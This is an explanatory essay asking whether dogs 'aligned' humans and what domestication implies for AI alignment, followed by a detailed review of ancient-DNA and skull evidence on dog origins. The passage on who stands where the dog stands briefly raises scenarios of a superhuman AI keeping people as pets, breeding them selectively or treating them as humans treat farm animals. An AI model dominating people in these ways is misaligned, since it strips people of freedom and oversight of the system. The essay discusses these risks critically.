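# Did dogs align humans? What domestication shows about weaker parties shaping stronger ones

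## The claim that dogs aligned humans

The domestic dog descends from the wolf and is the oldest domestic animal. *The Human-Dog Singularity* (Larson, 2025) describes the wolf as the first animal or plant to enter a strong commensal relationship with people. Commensal here means that one species lives off what another leaves behind. Unmistakable dogs are common in the archaeological record from about 15,000 years ago, according to Washington State University.

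Dogs have lately become an example in arguments about alignment, the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose own aims include the good of people. The problem looks hardest for superhuman AI, which would be better than people at nearly everything that matters for getting its way, because people could not overrule it. Some writers find the example of dogs reassuring. A dog is less intelligent than its owner and has almost no power over the household, yet the owner feeds it, houses it and pays the vet. If dogs brought that about, a weaker and less intelligent party can make a stronger one care for it, and perhaps people could do the same with AI.

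### Cowen's argument and its popular versions

The economist Tyler Cowen made the argument in Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) He says that babies and dogs, and for some people cats, already manipulate humans with something like superintelligence. Dogs "induced humans to be fond of them", he writes, and he points to what owners buy for them, from clothes and toys to advanced surgery. He wonders how much of this a dog would trade for meat, but notes that dogs get meat too.

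He judges the fit between the two species by both resources and preferences. He considers it poor in terms of resources, because owners spend too much time and money on their dogs and dogs scratch the sofa. He considers it closer in terms of preferences, because people and dogs have evolved to suit each other somewhat better and many owners think the money is well spent.

According to Cowen, dogs found it easier to fit in with human life, show affection and do some work, and in return people supported them and their puppies and helped them breed. No dog planned this, but the dogs that cooperated left more descendants, even though people spay a great many of them. People had some uses for the nastier dogs but mostly put them down or kept them away from children.

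The post begins with dogs influencing people but ends with people choosing which dogs reproduce, and those people seem to have already preferred friendly animals. Both could be true, and Cowen's word "co-evolved" covers both, but they support different lessons. A weaker party reshaped a stronger one if dogs changed what humans wanted, but the stronger party did the reshaping if people bred animals to suit wants they already had.

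Cowen draws his own lesson about chatbots, which he expects to become likeable because people will keep and recommend the ones that please them. He ends by asking why a "Darwinian/Coasean equilibrium" should seem so implausible for AGI. "Darwinian" refers to selection for friendliness, and "Coasean" to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain easily will tend to reach deals that benefit both. Cowen is disputing the assumption that humans and a powerful AI would have nothing to gain from dealing with each other.

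Later versions of the claim are looser and more cheerful. Deng Siyuan's Huxiu essay *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* ("Is AI Domesticating People the Next Episode of People Domesticating Dogs?", 2026) quotes a viral post in Chinese translation. According to the post, dogs stumbled on something that was an artificial superintelligence to them some 20,000 years ago. They now live among wonders they cannot understand, and beings whose thoughts they cannot follow meet their every need. There are about a billion dogs, most of them quite happy, and hardly any have to work.

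The joke form goes further and reverses the usual story of domestication. *I think I've solved the AI alignment problem* (2025), a blog post, proposes that dogs "domesticated humans" about 14,000 years ago and then improved them through Reinforcement Learning from Canine Feedback. The name is a pun on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to favor the kind they like. An undated column in Country News, written in a dog's voice, makes much the same joke, saying that dogs tricked humans into serving them cooked meat and let the humans think they were in charge.

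The joke that dogs aligned humans has a serious precedent. In *We Didn't Domesticate Dogs. They Domesticated Us*, Hare and Woods (2013) argued that friendly wolves sought out humans, rejecting the familiar picture of a hunter-gatherer who adopts wolf puppies and raises them by the campfire. Their argument is about who made the first move, which is much less than the title claims. A wolf could approach a camp, and its descendants could become dogs, without any lasting change in the people who lived there.

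### Who stands where the dog stands

Writers who compare AI with dogs differ on which party corresponds to the dog. In one version, humans are the dogs and a superhuman AI looks after them. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made this comparison in 2015. He reasoned that very intelligent machines would know they had to preserve nature, which includes humans (Snyder, 2015). In ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he said he wanted to be "the family pet" and that he had begun feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night, on the principle of treating others as he would want to be treated.

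The same picture can serve as a warning. Elon Musk, speaking around the same time, expected superintelligent machines to keep people much as people keep Labradors, and he did not mean it as good news. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, from August 2026, presents a similar remark by Shannon, the founder of information theory, as a warning. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* warns that useful collaboration with AI could slide into dependency, leaving people domesticated as wolves were. *Are we the Wolves now?* takes the comparison further and considers the possibility that AI would breed people selectively. It grants that dogs are generally happier than captive wolves, but adds that dogs had no choice.

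Sparrow (2024), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a benevolent superhuman AI would leave people unfree. He draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with their choices without regard to their interests, even if that power is never used. A pet is in this position even when its owner is gentle. Sparrow's objection is therefore that people should not want the dog's position, even if it is comfortable.

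Cowen instead casts AI systems as the dogs, which become friendly because people keep the friendly ones. According to the Substack writer daveshap, wolves began to hang around human settlements, and the survivors were those that humans tolerated, later fed, and finally chose to keep. In this account, no "canine alignment committee" wrote down what a dog should be like. The novelist David Brin is less confident that the process will run by itself. In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, Brin (2026) argues that to keep free-roaming AI agents like dogs instead of wolves, people must make them compete with one another under well-defined incentives.

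People can take comfort in the dog's position only if dogs won care from a party far stronger than themselves. For AI to turn out like a dog, it is enough that people shaped wolves by choosing among them, even if dogs never changed what humans want. Cowen wants both, since he expects affection to run in each direction. But casting AI as the dog has another problem. Deng points out in the Huxiu essay that the domesticating species was the more intelligent one in every past domestication, and people may not keep that advantage over AI.

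### What the words mean

The stronger party in a relationship is the one that can decide whether the weaker party survives and reproduces, when the weaker party cannot do the same to it. This definition does not depend on muscle or intelligence. A large dog can kill a person, but people are the stronger party because they decide which dogs breed and which die, and dogs have no such control over humanity's survival.

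Domestication is a lasting relationship in which one species lives in conditions that another sets, and changes genetically as a result. It differs from taming, which alters a single animal during its life. Handlers of wild-born Asian elephants have to train each new generation from scratch, according to Scientific American, whereas domestication produces inherited changes over generations. The magazine's definition also requires selection by humans, which would rule out "dogs domesticated humans" by definition. Under the wider definition above, the joke would be literally true only if humans lived in conditions that dogs set and had changed genetically as a result.

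A mutualism is a relationship between species that benefits both, such as the one between hunters and their dogs. In separate studies that Scientific American describes, Karen Lupo and Jeremy Koster found that people who hunt with a dog get more meat per hour of effort than people who hunt without one, even after the dog has eaten its share. Neither hunter nor dog has to care about the other for both to benefit. In an asymmetric mutualism, one partner has far more power over the other's fate.

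The canine argument also depends on three words that are easy to run together: influence, control and alignment.

Influence is any effect that one party has on what another does, whether or not it helps the first party. Mosquitoes influence people a great deal. Because of them, people hang nets over their beds, drain ponds and spray insecticide, none of which helps mosquitoes.

Control is the ability to direct or stop an agent whatever its own aims are. A rider controls a horse with reins and legs, and a well-trained horse turns left when the rider asks even if it would rather go back to the stable.

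An agent is aligned with another party when its own aims include that party's good, or what that party wants. A parent who wants a child to thrive is aligned with the child, and keeps acting for the child even when nobody is watching or the child has no way to insist. What is good for a party can conflict with what it wants, as when a dog begs for chocolate and its owner refuses. People usually speak of aligning AI with humans, but either party can be aligned with the other. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) argues that humanity should also align itself with the needs of AI.

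A dog that whines at the door until someone opens it has influence. An owner who lies awake worrying about the dog's health seems aligned with it. The dog has no control in either case, because it cannot stop an owner who has decided to give it away. Evidence that dogs aligned humans therefore has to include things people do for the dogs' sake, not just things they do because of dogs.

### The argument in four premises

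In its full form, with people in the dog's place, the argument rests on four premises:

1. Dogs, or the wolves they came from, began the relationship or steered it.
2. Dogs changed what humans want.
3. The care that resulted is dependable and serves the dogs.
4. The same causes would operate between people and a superhuman AI.

Starting a relationship is different from steering it, and the popular accounts mostly address how this one started. The narrator of a PBS video says "Dogs adopted us", arguing that wolf packs could hunt perfectly well alone, that early humans tended to kill rival carnivores, and that wolves tolerant of people could have lived on scraps. Evidence that people took pups from dens and raised them would count against this, as would signs that people decided from early on which animals bred. A third possibility comes from the anthropologist Robert Quinlan, quoted by Washington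 State University, who thinks the relationship probably started by accident. Wolves that came for the scraps and benefited from them would have started the relationship without steering it. The lack of a plan doesn't by itself rule out steering, since Cowen never supposed that dogs had one. Evidence that the behaviour of early dogs changed what people did, in ways that favoured the dogs, would support the claim that dogs steered the relationship.

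The argument depends most on the second premise, because dogs aligned humans only if they changed what humans want. That change could be genetic, or parents could pass it to children through upbringing. But people may already have been disposed to care for small, dependent, friendly creatures, perhaps because they have to care for babies. Cowen hints at this possibility when he pairs dogs with babies, but he does not pursue it. If it is right, dogs adapted to an existing human preference, and the changes should appear mainly in dogs. Finding that pattern would weaken the premise, as would evidence that people whose ancestors had little contact with dogs warm to them just as readily. The matter is already settled for daveshap, who argues that humans did the selecting and selected for what was useful to humans.

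Whether the care is reliable depends partly on what happens when it becomes inconvenient. Conditional care lasts only while a condition such as usefulness, low cost or ownership holds. The third premise would be doubtful if people commonly abandoned or killed dogs once such a condition lapsed, or if they bred dogs for looks at the expense of the animals' health. The large number of dogs doesn't resolve this concern, since chickens far outnumber dogs and nobody cites them as proof of successful alignment. It also matters which dogs are meant. The PBS narrator says about 85 percent of domestic dogs live on human waste, which is hard to reconcile with the viral post's description of dogs as having their every need met by someone.

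Deng offers the working horse as a comparison. The United States had more than 26 million working horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million horses in 1960, a fall of 88 percent, after cars and tractors took over their work. Horses had been valuable to people for thousands of years, but this did not protect them once engines could do the job more cheaply. Dogs may be different, since many owners keep them for company and expect no work. That depends on whether the owners' affection lasts when it requires sacrifice.

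The fourth premise could fail even if the other three were true. It would be in doubt if people came to care for dogs because of conditions specific to the two species: mammals that raise dependent young, a partner that could find meat, and thousands of years in which unfriendly animals died and friendly ones bred. In the blog post that joked about canine feedback, dogs start with a "basic shared mammalian embodiment", which no AI has. Geoffrey Hinton compares people and AI to a baby and its mother, which raises the same doubt because evolution prepared the mother to care for her baby. Dogs were also useful to people, but people may not be useful to a superhuman AI if it can do for itself everything they might offer.

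One possible cause does connect the two cases. AI systems learn from what people have written, and people have written a great deal about loving their dogs. But they have also written about how animals are treated on farms and in laboratories. In *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), the campaign group Rise for Animals fears that AI will learn from how humans treat other species and treat humans the same way. For the fourth premise to hold, an AI would have to treat people as people treat the dogs they love, but most animals kept by humans are not treated that way.

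## What ancient DNA and bones show about the first dogs

Whether dogs began or steered their relationship with people depends partly on when the first dogs lived and how people treated them. Popular accounts date the first dogs to anywhere from 14,000 to 20,000 years ago. Until recently, however, the oldest animals that geneticists had securely identified as dogs from nuclear DNA, which is inherited from both parents, lived about 10,900 years ago at Veretye in north-western Russia.

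Two papers in *Nature* in March 2026 changed that. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) identified a dog from 15,800 years ago in Türkiye and another from 14,300 years ago in Britain. *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues, 2026) tested 216 dog and wolf remains and confirmed a 14,200-year-old dog in Switzerland. All three animals lived with hunter-gatherers, thousands of years before farming reached Europe.

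### How researchers tell a dog from a wolf

The first dogs were slightly altered wolves, so their bones are hard to recognise. Modern dogs tend to have shorter muzzles than wolves, and most have a visible step between muzzle and forehead. But the skulls of wolves and wolf-like dog breeds overlap almost completely in length and width. A newer method, geometric morphometrics, compares the three-dimensional positions of many points on the skull to separate shape from size. It needs a fairly complete skull, but most Ice Age remains are fragments.

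For a long time, genetic studies of early dogs relied on mitochondrial DNA, a short loop of DNA that animals inherit only from their mothers. Each cell holds many copies, so some often survive when the rest of the DNA has decayed. But it traces only one line of ancestors, from mother to grandmother and so on. Dogs carry five main groups of maternal lineages, and each group has wolves among its closest relatives. Marsh and colleagues found an Ice Age wolf at Grotta Continenza in Italy whose mitochondrial DNA is closer to one whole group of dogs than that group is to other dogs.

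Nuclear DNA is much more reliable because it combines contributions from a great many ancestors, but it is hard to find enough of it. Bergström and colleagues screened bones from before the arrival of farming, and in 79 percent of them, less than 1 percent of the DNA came from the animal itself. Much of the DNA in old bone comes from microbes.

They dealt with this using a method called capture. They chose 486,547 places in the genome where dogs or wolves differ from one another and made short synthetic strands of DNA, each 52 letters long, to match the sequence around each place. They then mixed the strands with DNA from a bone for 24 hours. Fragments of dog or wolf DNA stuck to the matching strands, magnetic beads held them, and the team washed away most of the rest. In most bones this raised the share of DNA from the animal itself 10- to 100-fold. Data from about 500 of the chosen places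 were enough to tell a dog from a wolf.

The test uses a statistic called outgroup *f*3, which measures how much history two populations share after splitting from a third, the outgroup. Genetic variants become more or less common by chance from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. Two populations both inherit the changes that happened before they separated, then drift independently.

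To calculate the statistic, researchers take the frequency of each variant in population A, population B and the outgroup O, and average the following product over all the variants:

*f*3(A, B; O) = average of (a − o) × (b − o)

If a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the outgroup and 0.8 in both A and B, the product of the two differences is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If the frequency is 0.8 in A but 0.2 in B, the product is −0.09. When A and B have drifted independently, positive and negative products cancel out, so the average is close to zero. A long shared history produces more positive products than negative ones.

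Bergström and colleagues compared DNA from each bone with that of a Basenji, an African dog breed, and used a modern wolf from Xinjiang in western China as the outgroup. Known dogs scored clearly higher than known wolves, so the team could use the scores to classify 141 of the 216 remains, including 133 of the 138 on which they had used DNA capture.

The test identifies relatives of living dogs. If Ice Age people domesticated another group of wolves whose line later died out, the test would classify them as wolves. Bergström and colleagues acknowledge this and use the word "dog" only for the known lineage. The test would also classify a tame wolf as a wolf.

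Researchers also need a reliable date for each bone. Radiocarbon dating measures how much of a radioactive form of carbon remains in the bone, since this carbon decays at a known rate after death. The age of the surrounding layer is not a safe substitute, because the layer can be much older than the bone. At the Ice Age sites of Goyet in Belgium and Předmostí in Czechia, Bergström and colleagues identified dogs whose bones were only 2,300 and 2,900 years old. A dog that Marsh and colleagues sampled from a supposed Ice Age layer at Wezmeh Cave in Iran died about 1,500 years ago.

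Several bones from Gnirshöhle, a cave in Germany, are about 15,400 years old and contained dog DNA, but Bergström and colleagues concluded that they were probably wolf bones contaminated with DNA from modern dogs. The dog DNA closely resembled that of the Bernese mountain dog, a modern breed. It also showed little of the chemical damage that builds up over thousands of years. Damage appeared at 1 to 8 percent of the relevant strand ends, compared with 31 to 40 percent in wolf remains from the same cave.

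### Why the oldest candidates turned out to be wolves

Some researchers used to place the first dogs more than 30,000 years ago, mainly because of a few skulls. One came from Razboinichya Cave in the Altai Mountains of Siberia. Ovodov and colleagues (2011), in *A 33,000-Year-Old Incipient Dog from the Altai Mountains of Siberia*, found that it was unlike both ancient and modern wolves and most resembled dogs that lived in Greenland about 1,000 years ago. They called it an "incipient dog" and suggested that the coldest part of the Ice Age had cut its domestication short.

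DNA at first seemed to confirm this, but geneticists later read the animal's nuclear genome and found that it was a wolf. *Ancient DNA Analysis Affirms the Canid from Altai as a Primitive Dog* had compared 413 letters of its mitochondrial DNA with those of other animals and found them closer to modern dogs and prehistoric American dogs than to living wolves. But such a short stretch of DNA from one maternal line reveals little about an animal's other ancestors, and living wolves were a poor guide to the wolves of its own time.

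The skulls from Goyet, about 34,000 years old, and Předmostí, about 28,500 years old, were also first identified as dogs and later as wolves. According to Marsh and colleagues, their nuclear genomes belong to wolf populations that have since died out. A skull from Eliseevichi in western Russia, about 17,600 years old, was also reclassified as a wolf.

Extinct wolves help explain the confusion. In *Genomes of Pleistocene Siberian Wolves Uncover Multiple Extinct Wolf Lineages* (2021), Ramos-Madrigal and colleagues found that four Ice Age specimens from Siberia had each branched off separately from the line that led to today's wolves and dogs. Comparing an Ice Age skull with modern wolves therefore leaves out much of the variety that once existed, and an unusual wolf can look like an early dog.

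A later animal from Goyet shows that signs of human contact are not enough to identify a dog. It lived about 13,700 years ago, when there were certainly dogs in Europe. Archaeologists had suggested that it was a dog because it was small and its bones had red stains and had been worked by people. Bergström and colleagues found that its ancestry was entirely wolf, but they add that people could still have tamed it. Hunter-gatherers may have interacted with many wolves that left no descendants among dogs, and signs of handling cannot distinguish those wolves from the ancestors of dogs.

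### The dogs of Pınarbaşı and Gough's Cave

Marsh and colleagues obtained nuclear DNA from one dog at Pınarbaşı, a hunter-gatherer site on the central Anatolian plateau in Türkiye, and one at Gough's Cave in Somerset, south-west England. Radiocarbon dating places the Pınarbaşı dog at about 15,800 years ago and the Gough's Cave dog at about 14,300. The team also identified a wolf of about the same age as the Gough's Cave dog in the same deposit.

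The two dogs lived at opposite ends of the known range of Ice Age dogs, yet each was genetically closer to the other than to any other dog in the study. They belonged to one population that had spread widely in a fairly short time. Marsh and colleagues estimate from the number of differences in the dogs' mitochondrial DNA that the two last shared a maternal ancestor about 16,900 years ago, with a likely range of 18,600 to 15,900.

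Their mitochondrial DNA also helped to settle some older cases. It belongs to a small group, which the team named C5, that also includes suspected dogs from Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany, Kesslerloch in Switzerland and Grotta Paglicci in Italy. Researchers had been unable to classify this group with confidence because it lies just outside the variation found in later dogs. Nuclear DNA now plainly shows that two of its members were dogs, so the others very probably were too. This inference relies on maternal lines, which misled researchers at Razboinichya, but Bergström and colleagues supported it independently by confirming a dog at Kesslerloch from nuclear DNA.

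| Site | Approximate age (years) | Current classification | Genetic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyet, Belgium | 34,000 | Wolf | Nuclear |
| Razboinichya, Siberia | 33,000 | Wolf | Nuclear |
| Předmostí, Czechia | 28,500 | Wolf | Nuclear |
| Eliseevichi, Russia | 17,600 | Wolf | Nuclear |
| Pınarbaşı, Türkiye | 15,800 | Dog | Nuclear and mitochondrial |
| Gough's Cave, Britain | 14,300 | Dog | Nuclear and mitochondrial |
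| Bonn-Oberkassel, Germany | 14,300 | Dog | Mitochondrial |
| Kesslerloch, Switzerland | 14,200 | Dog | Nuclear and mitochondrial |
| Grotta Paglicci, Italy | 14,100 | Dog | Mitochondrial |

The people who lived with these dogs were much less alike. Those at Gough's Cave belonged to the Magdalenian, a hunting culture of western Europe with its own distinct ancestry. Marsh and colleagues link the dogs from Germany, Switzerland and Italy with the Epigravettian, a culture that spread from the south and eventually replaced the Magdalenian, and the Pınarbaşı dog with Anatolian hunter-gatherers. (Bergström and colleagues assign Kesslerloch to the Magdalenian instead.)

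Marsh and colleagues compared human and dog histories using DNA from both species at 35 sites in Eurasia and North America. For every pair of sites, they used outgroup *f*3 to calculate how much ancestry the people shared and how much the dogs shared. After allowing for distance and age, they found a correlation of about 0.40 between the two. Where people were closely related, their dogs tended to be too, as one would expect if people took dogs with them when they moved. The correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, though the team calls it strong.

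Pınarbaşı and Gough's Cave are among the exceptions, because the dogs are far more alike than the people. Marsh and colleagues think dogs probably spread across Europe with Epigravettian people about 16,000 years ago, and that Magdalenian groups got dogs from them. The people at Gough's Cave have no detectable Epigravettian ancestry, so the dogs seem to have passed between groups that had few or no children together. The team cannot rule out that dogs spread through other networks of contact. Bergström and colleagues find a similar account attractive, but note that possible dog remains from Spain, about 17,000 years old, would be too early to fit it.

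If people gave or traded dogs to their neighbours, they already had some control over where the animals went. But a dog can also wander from one camp to the next and stay where there is food, and the genetic result would look the same.

#### Food, burial and a pierced jaw

Chemical traces in bone give some idea of what these dogs ate. Marsh and colleagues measured a heavy form of nitrogen in individual amino acids, the building blocks of protein. This nitrogen builds up in glutamic acid with each step up the food chain but changes little in phenylalanine. The difference between the two shows how high on the food chain an animal fed, and it is particularly large in animals that fed from long aquatic food chains.

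At Pınarbaşı the gap was large enough in both people and dogs to suggest that they ate food from the water. The dogs were newborn or close to it, so the measurements mostly reflect what their mothers had eaten. Small freshwater fish are common in the layers where people lived. Because these fish were probably caught in nets, Marsh and colleagues infer that people were feeding the dogs "directly or indirectly". Indirect feeding could include scavenging, since a mother dog that stole fish guts from the edge of a camp would leave much the same chemical record as one fed by hand.

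The evidence from Gough's Cave is weaker still. Dogs and people there had similar diets, but the wolf's diet was similar too. Perhaps that wolf also lived close to people, or perhaps all three hunted the same animals.

People at Pınarbaşı buried newborn and young dogs in the same part of the site as their own dead. At Gough's Cave, somebody pierced a hole through a dead dog's lower jaw, in the hollow where the chewing muscle attaches. People there also shaped human skulls into cups, engraved human bones and ate their dead, apparently as a funeral custom. Marsh and colleagues interpret the evidence from both sites as symbolic treatment of dogs as well as people.

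Burial next to people suggests that the pups mattered to someone. The jaw is harder to interpret because it shows only what somebody did with a bone after the dog died, and it could equally have been a mark of respect or an ornament. Neither find shows whether people made sacrifices to care for a living dog. The best early evidence of that is a sick puppy at Bonn-Oberkassel.

#### Separation from wolves

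Dogs and wolves have both lived in western Eurasia for more than 15,000 years, and they can still produce fertile young together. Even so, Marsh and colleagues found that dogs there gained little or no wolf ancestry after the Ice Age, apart from some mixing in the Near East more than 7,000 years ago. By contrast, the pigs that farmers brought to Europe interbred extensively with wild boar, and the cattle with aurochs, their wild ancestors.

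From early on, therefore, something kept dogs and wolves apart. People may have killed hybrid pups or stopped their dogs from mating with wolves, in which case they were already shaping the relationship. Or the animals' ordinary behaviour may have kept them apart, since wolves often kill dogs and a dog living in a camp may seldom meet a wolf willing to mate with it. Marsh and colleagues do not identify the cause.

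### Kesslerloch and the case against a separate European origin

Europe has the oldest bones that look like a dog's, so some researchers proposed that Europeans domesticated local wolves independently of people in Asia, and that dogs from the east later replaced these first European dogs. Bergström and colleagues tested this at Kesslerloch, a cave near the Swiss-German border, where they sampled 104 remains. Of those that gave a result, 62 came from wolves and one from a dog, although several of the wolf bones may belong to the same animal.

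Archaeologists had already identified that one specimen as a dog from its shape, so its DNA could test whether it came from a separate domestication of European wolves. If it had, it would have shared no more ancestry with a Basenji than any other wolf did. But it scored clearly as a dog. Like other early European dogs, it was also genetically closer to Ice Age wolves from Siberia than to the European wolves that lived around it. Bergström and colleagues therefore reject the idea that Ice Age dogs in Europe derived *wholly* from a separate domestication, though their methods could have missed a small contribution from local wolves.

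The Kesslerloch dog was genetically closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones, so the dogs of the two regions had begun to diverge before it was born. Bergström and colleagues think it reasonable to place domestication several thousand years earlier to allow time for this, but they do not give a date.

The dog also had the low genetic diversity typical of dogs, about a third less than that of wolves at the end of the Ice Age. Bergström and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss happened during domestication itself. Such a loss occurs when a population descends from few animals. It would fit equally well with people raising a handful of litters or with a few unusually bold wolves settling near camps.

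Dogs continued to pass between groups of people after the Ice Age. Marsh and colleagues found that dogs living in Serbia and north-western Russia before farming arrived had, on average, 44 percent of their ancestry from an eastern population related to early Siberian dogs. They think the eastern dogs came west with migrating hunter-gatherers. About 20 percent of the ancestry of modern European breeds still comes from that eastern population.

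When farmers later moved into Europe from south-west Asia, they brought dogs but also adopted many that were already there. Early European farmers typically got at least 70 to 80 percent of their ancestry from south-west Asia. Bergström and colleagues estimate that dogs of the period got 21 to 25 percent of theirs from there in Scotland and 33 to 34 percent in Croatia and Serbia, with a maximum of 66 percent in a dog from Greece. Europe's hunter-gatherers therefore contributed a smaller share of the farmers' ancestry than their dogs contributed to that of the farmers' dogs. Modern European dogs may owe about half their ancestry to the dogs of hunter-gatherers.

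### One wolf ancestry or two

Four years earlier, some of the same researchers had reached a more complicated result by analysing 72 ancient wolf genomes from the past 100,000 years. *Grey wolf genomic history reveals a dual ancestry of dogs* (Bergström, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) found that dogs were closer overall to ancient wolves from eastern Eurasia than to those from the west. Early dogs in Siberia, East Asia and the Americas seemed to come entirely from this eastern source. Dogs in the Near East and Africa also seemed to have ancestry from a second source, related to the wolves of south-west Asia today. The team estimated that this second source contributed 56 percent of the ancestry of a dog that lived about 7,200 years ago in what is now Israel, and 37 percent of the Basenji's.

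Two histories could explain this. People might have domesticated wolves twice, in the east and in the west, after which the two kinds of dog mixed. Or they might have domesticated wolves once, in the east, and the dogs interbred with local wolves after reaching the Near East. The 2022 data fitted both, but Bergström and colleagues said that the ancestry of the earliest western dogs would help to decide between them. If it was purely western, people must have domesticated wolves twice, whereas eastern ancestry would favour a single domestication.

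The 2026 results point towards a single domestication. The Kesslerloch dog and an 11,400-year-old dog from Boncuklu in Anatolia both fit a model with only eastern ancestry, although both show a slight shift towards the west that could reflect a small western contribution. In their 2026 paper, Marsh and colleagues found some affinity with Near Eastern wolves in the Pınarbaşı dog, but more in the farmers' dogs of thousands of years later. They conclude that the western ancestry probably came from interbreeding with wolves in one region over a limited period, but they still consider a separate domestication in the Near East possible.

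The estimated western share also shrank. For the same dog from Israel, Marsh and colleagues estimate 13.5 or 19 percent, depending on the method, and for the Basenji about 14 to 17 percent. One reason is that they used a different wolf to model western ancestry. The 2022 estimates relied on a living Syrian wolf, and Bergström and colleagues had warned that such a wolf might have dogs among its ancestors, which would inflate the result. Marsh and colleagues used a wolf that died in Iran about 2,700 years ago. They also measured only the ancestry beyond what the Pınarbaşı dog had, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

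Nobody has found the wolves from which dogs descend. The closest match in the 2022 study was a group of Siberian wolves from 23,000 to 13,000 years ago, but the team tested one of them and firmly ruled it out as a direct ancestor. The team suspects that the ancestors lived outside the regions it sampled, which were Europe, north-eastern Siberia and North America.

### When dogs began to look like dogs

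The bones suggest a much later beginning for dogs than the DNA does. *The emergence and diversification of dog morphology* (Evin and colleagues, 2025) used geometric morphometrics to compare 643 skulls from the past 50,000 years. According to Dunham, who reported on the study, 158 came from modern dogs and 86 from modern wolves. The earliest skull with a distinctly dog-like shape, from Veretye, was about 11,000 years old. None of the Ice Age skulls in the sample, including some that earlier researchers had proposed as "proto-dogs", was shaped like a domestic dog's.

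After that, dogs changed fairly quickly. According to the University of Exeter, which led the project with France's national research centre, the CNRS, dogs' skulls became smaller between 9,700 and 8,700 years ago. They began to vary more in shape from about 8,200 years ago and more in size from about 7,700. By the time of the first farmers, dogs were twice as varied as the Ice Age specimens and half as varied as dogs are now, although none yet resembled a bulldog or a borzoi. Kennel clubs produced the extremes thousands of years later.

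Together with the DNA, this implies that dogs existed for nearly 5,000 years before the first skull recognisable as a dog's. Part of that gap may be due to which bones happened to survive. Evin and colleagues needed skulls, but the pierced bone from Gough's Cave is a lower jaw, and several of the Pınarbaşı dogs were newborn pups. If the gap is real, the first dogs looked much like wolves and differed from them in behaviour or in where they lived. People would then not have begun by breeding animals for a new appearance, but they could still have been choosing the tamest ones, since a preference for calm animals might not show in the skull for a long time.

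### What the dates leave open

The oldest confirmed dog lived about 15,800 years ago, so dogs had originated by then, and probably some time before. The earliest possible date is much less certain. Estimates of when the ancestors of dogs separated from those of modern wolves range from 40,000 to 14,000 years ago, according to a 2022 paper by Bergström and colleagues. Their own data indicate that the ancestors of dogs were still exchanging genes with other wolves until at least 28,000 years ago.

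But the separation of two lineages is a different event from domestication, and either could have come first. Ice or distance might have divided two groups of wolves thousands of years before one of them had anything to do with people. Or wolves might have lived around human camps for many generations while still mating with wild wolves, so that domestication began before the lineages separated. *Japanese wolves are most closely related to dogs* also treats when dogs began to associate with people as a separate question.

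This leaves a gap from 28,000 to 15,800 years ago. Dogs probably originated in this period, but no one has found a confirmed dog from it. *The first evidence for Late Pleistocene dogs in Italy* (Boschin et al., 2020) describes a possible one, a small canid from Grotta Paglicci that lived just after the coldest part of the Ice Age. Boschin and colleagues suggest that wolves had begun to scavenge around people, and that this led to domestication. But small size may not identify a dog, since the wolf from Goyet was also as small as people expected an early dog to be.

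Other researchers think that people started domestication by raising wolf pups, and neither 2026 paper can show which account is right. Genomes can show which animals interbred, but not whether a wolf walked up to a camp or a person carried a pup back to one. The people at Pınarbaşı may have buried their pups hundreds of dog generations after that first contact, when dogs had long been living in camps.

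## Whether wolves joined people or people raised wolves

Researchers explain the step from wolf to dog in two main ways. In the commensal account, wolves came to human camps for food, and those that tolerated people gradually became dogs. In the pup-adoption account, people took young wolves from their dens and raised them. The premise that dogs began the relationship depends on something like the commensal account.

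Expert opinion has shifted. In 2015, an article in *Science* reported that most experts thought dogs had domesticated themselves. According to a 2026 review, *Companion animals support human wellbeing and health*, recent mainstream opinion favours the idea that people raised wolf pups.

### How wolves could have domesticated themselves

Raymond and Lorna Coppinger gave the commensal account its best-known form in a 2001 book, drawing on free-roaming dogs that live on rubbish dumps in Africa and Latin America. Serpell (2021), in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?*, traces the idea back to the 1950s, when Konrad Lorenz imagined wild canines following bands of hunters for scraps and barking when a large predator came near.

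The process starts when wolves come to eat the bones, offal and spoiled meat that pile up around a camp. Wolves differ in flight distance, which is how close they let a person come before running away. A wolf that runs as soon as someone appears eats less than one that stays. If boldness is partly inherited, the bolder wolves around the camp leave more young, and each generation flees a little later than the last. Raymond Coppinger told PBS that tameness means only being able "to eat in the presence of human beings".

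The bold wolves must then mate mainly with one another, or interbreeding with shy wolves from outside will keep undoing the change. Eventually people notice that some of the animals warn of strangers or track game well, and they start to feed and protect those animals. Human selection begins only at this point, and no stage requires anyone to intend to create dogs.

In this account, wolves begin the relationship and have a little influence over it, since their warnings lead people to feed them. But people, the stronger party, choose which animals to reward, and so they increasingly influence which wolves breed.

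Serpell objects that Coppinger's definition of tameness is too weak. An animal that has merely stopped running away, like a pigeon in a city square, is habituated, while a socialised animal has bonded with people and seeks them out. Hunting, herding and guarding with dogs all depend on such bonds, and a wolf forms them easily only in the first weeks of life. Even if wolves came for the scraps, someone probably had to handle their pups before they could become working dogs.

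Dogs that live without owners offer some support for the commensal account. Wolves usually breed in lasting pairs, and both parents care for the pups. *Mating system of free-ranging domestic dogs and its consequences for dog evolution* (Car, Adavoudi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that steady food around people made the father's help less important, so early dogs began to breed with several partners without human intervention. The study used DNA from 526 free-ranging dogs in Morocco, Italy and Ukraine to work out family trees. Both sexes had several partners, and in Morocco 7 of 24 litters had more than one father.

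Mating was not random, however. Some pairs in Morocco and Italy had between two and five litters together, which was unlikely in simulations of random mating. If early dogs also preferred familiar partners, those living around a camp would have bred mostly with one another and seldom with passing wolves. But today's free-ranging dogs come after more than 15,000 years of life with people, and their habits may differ from those of the first wolves at a camp.

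### A simulation of wolves turning into dogs

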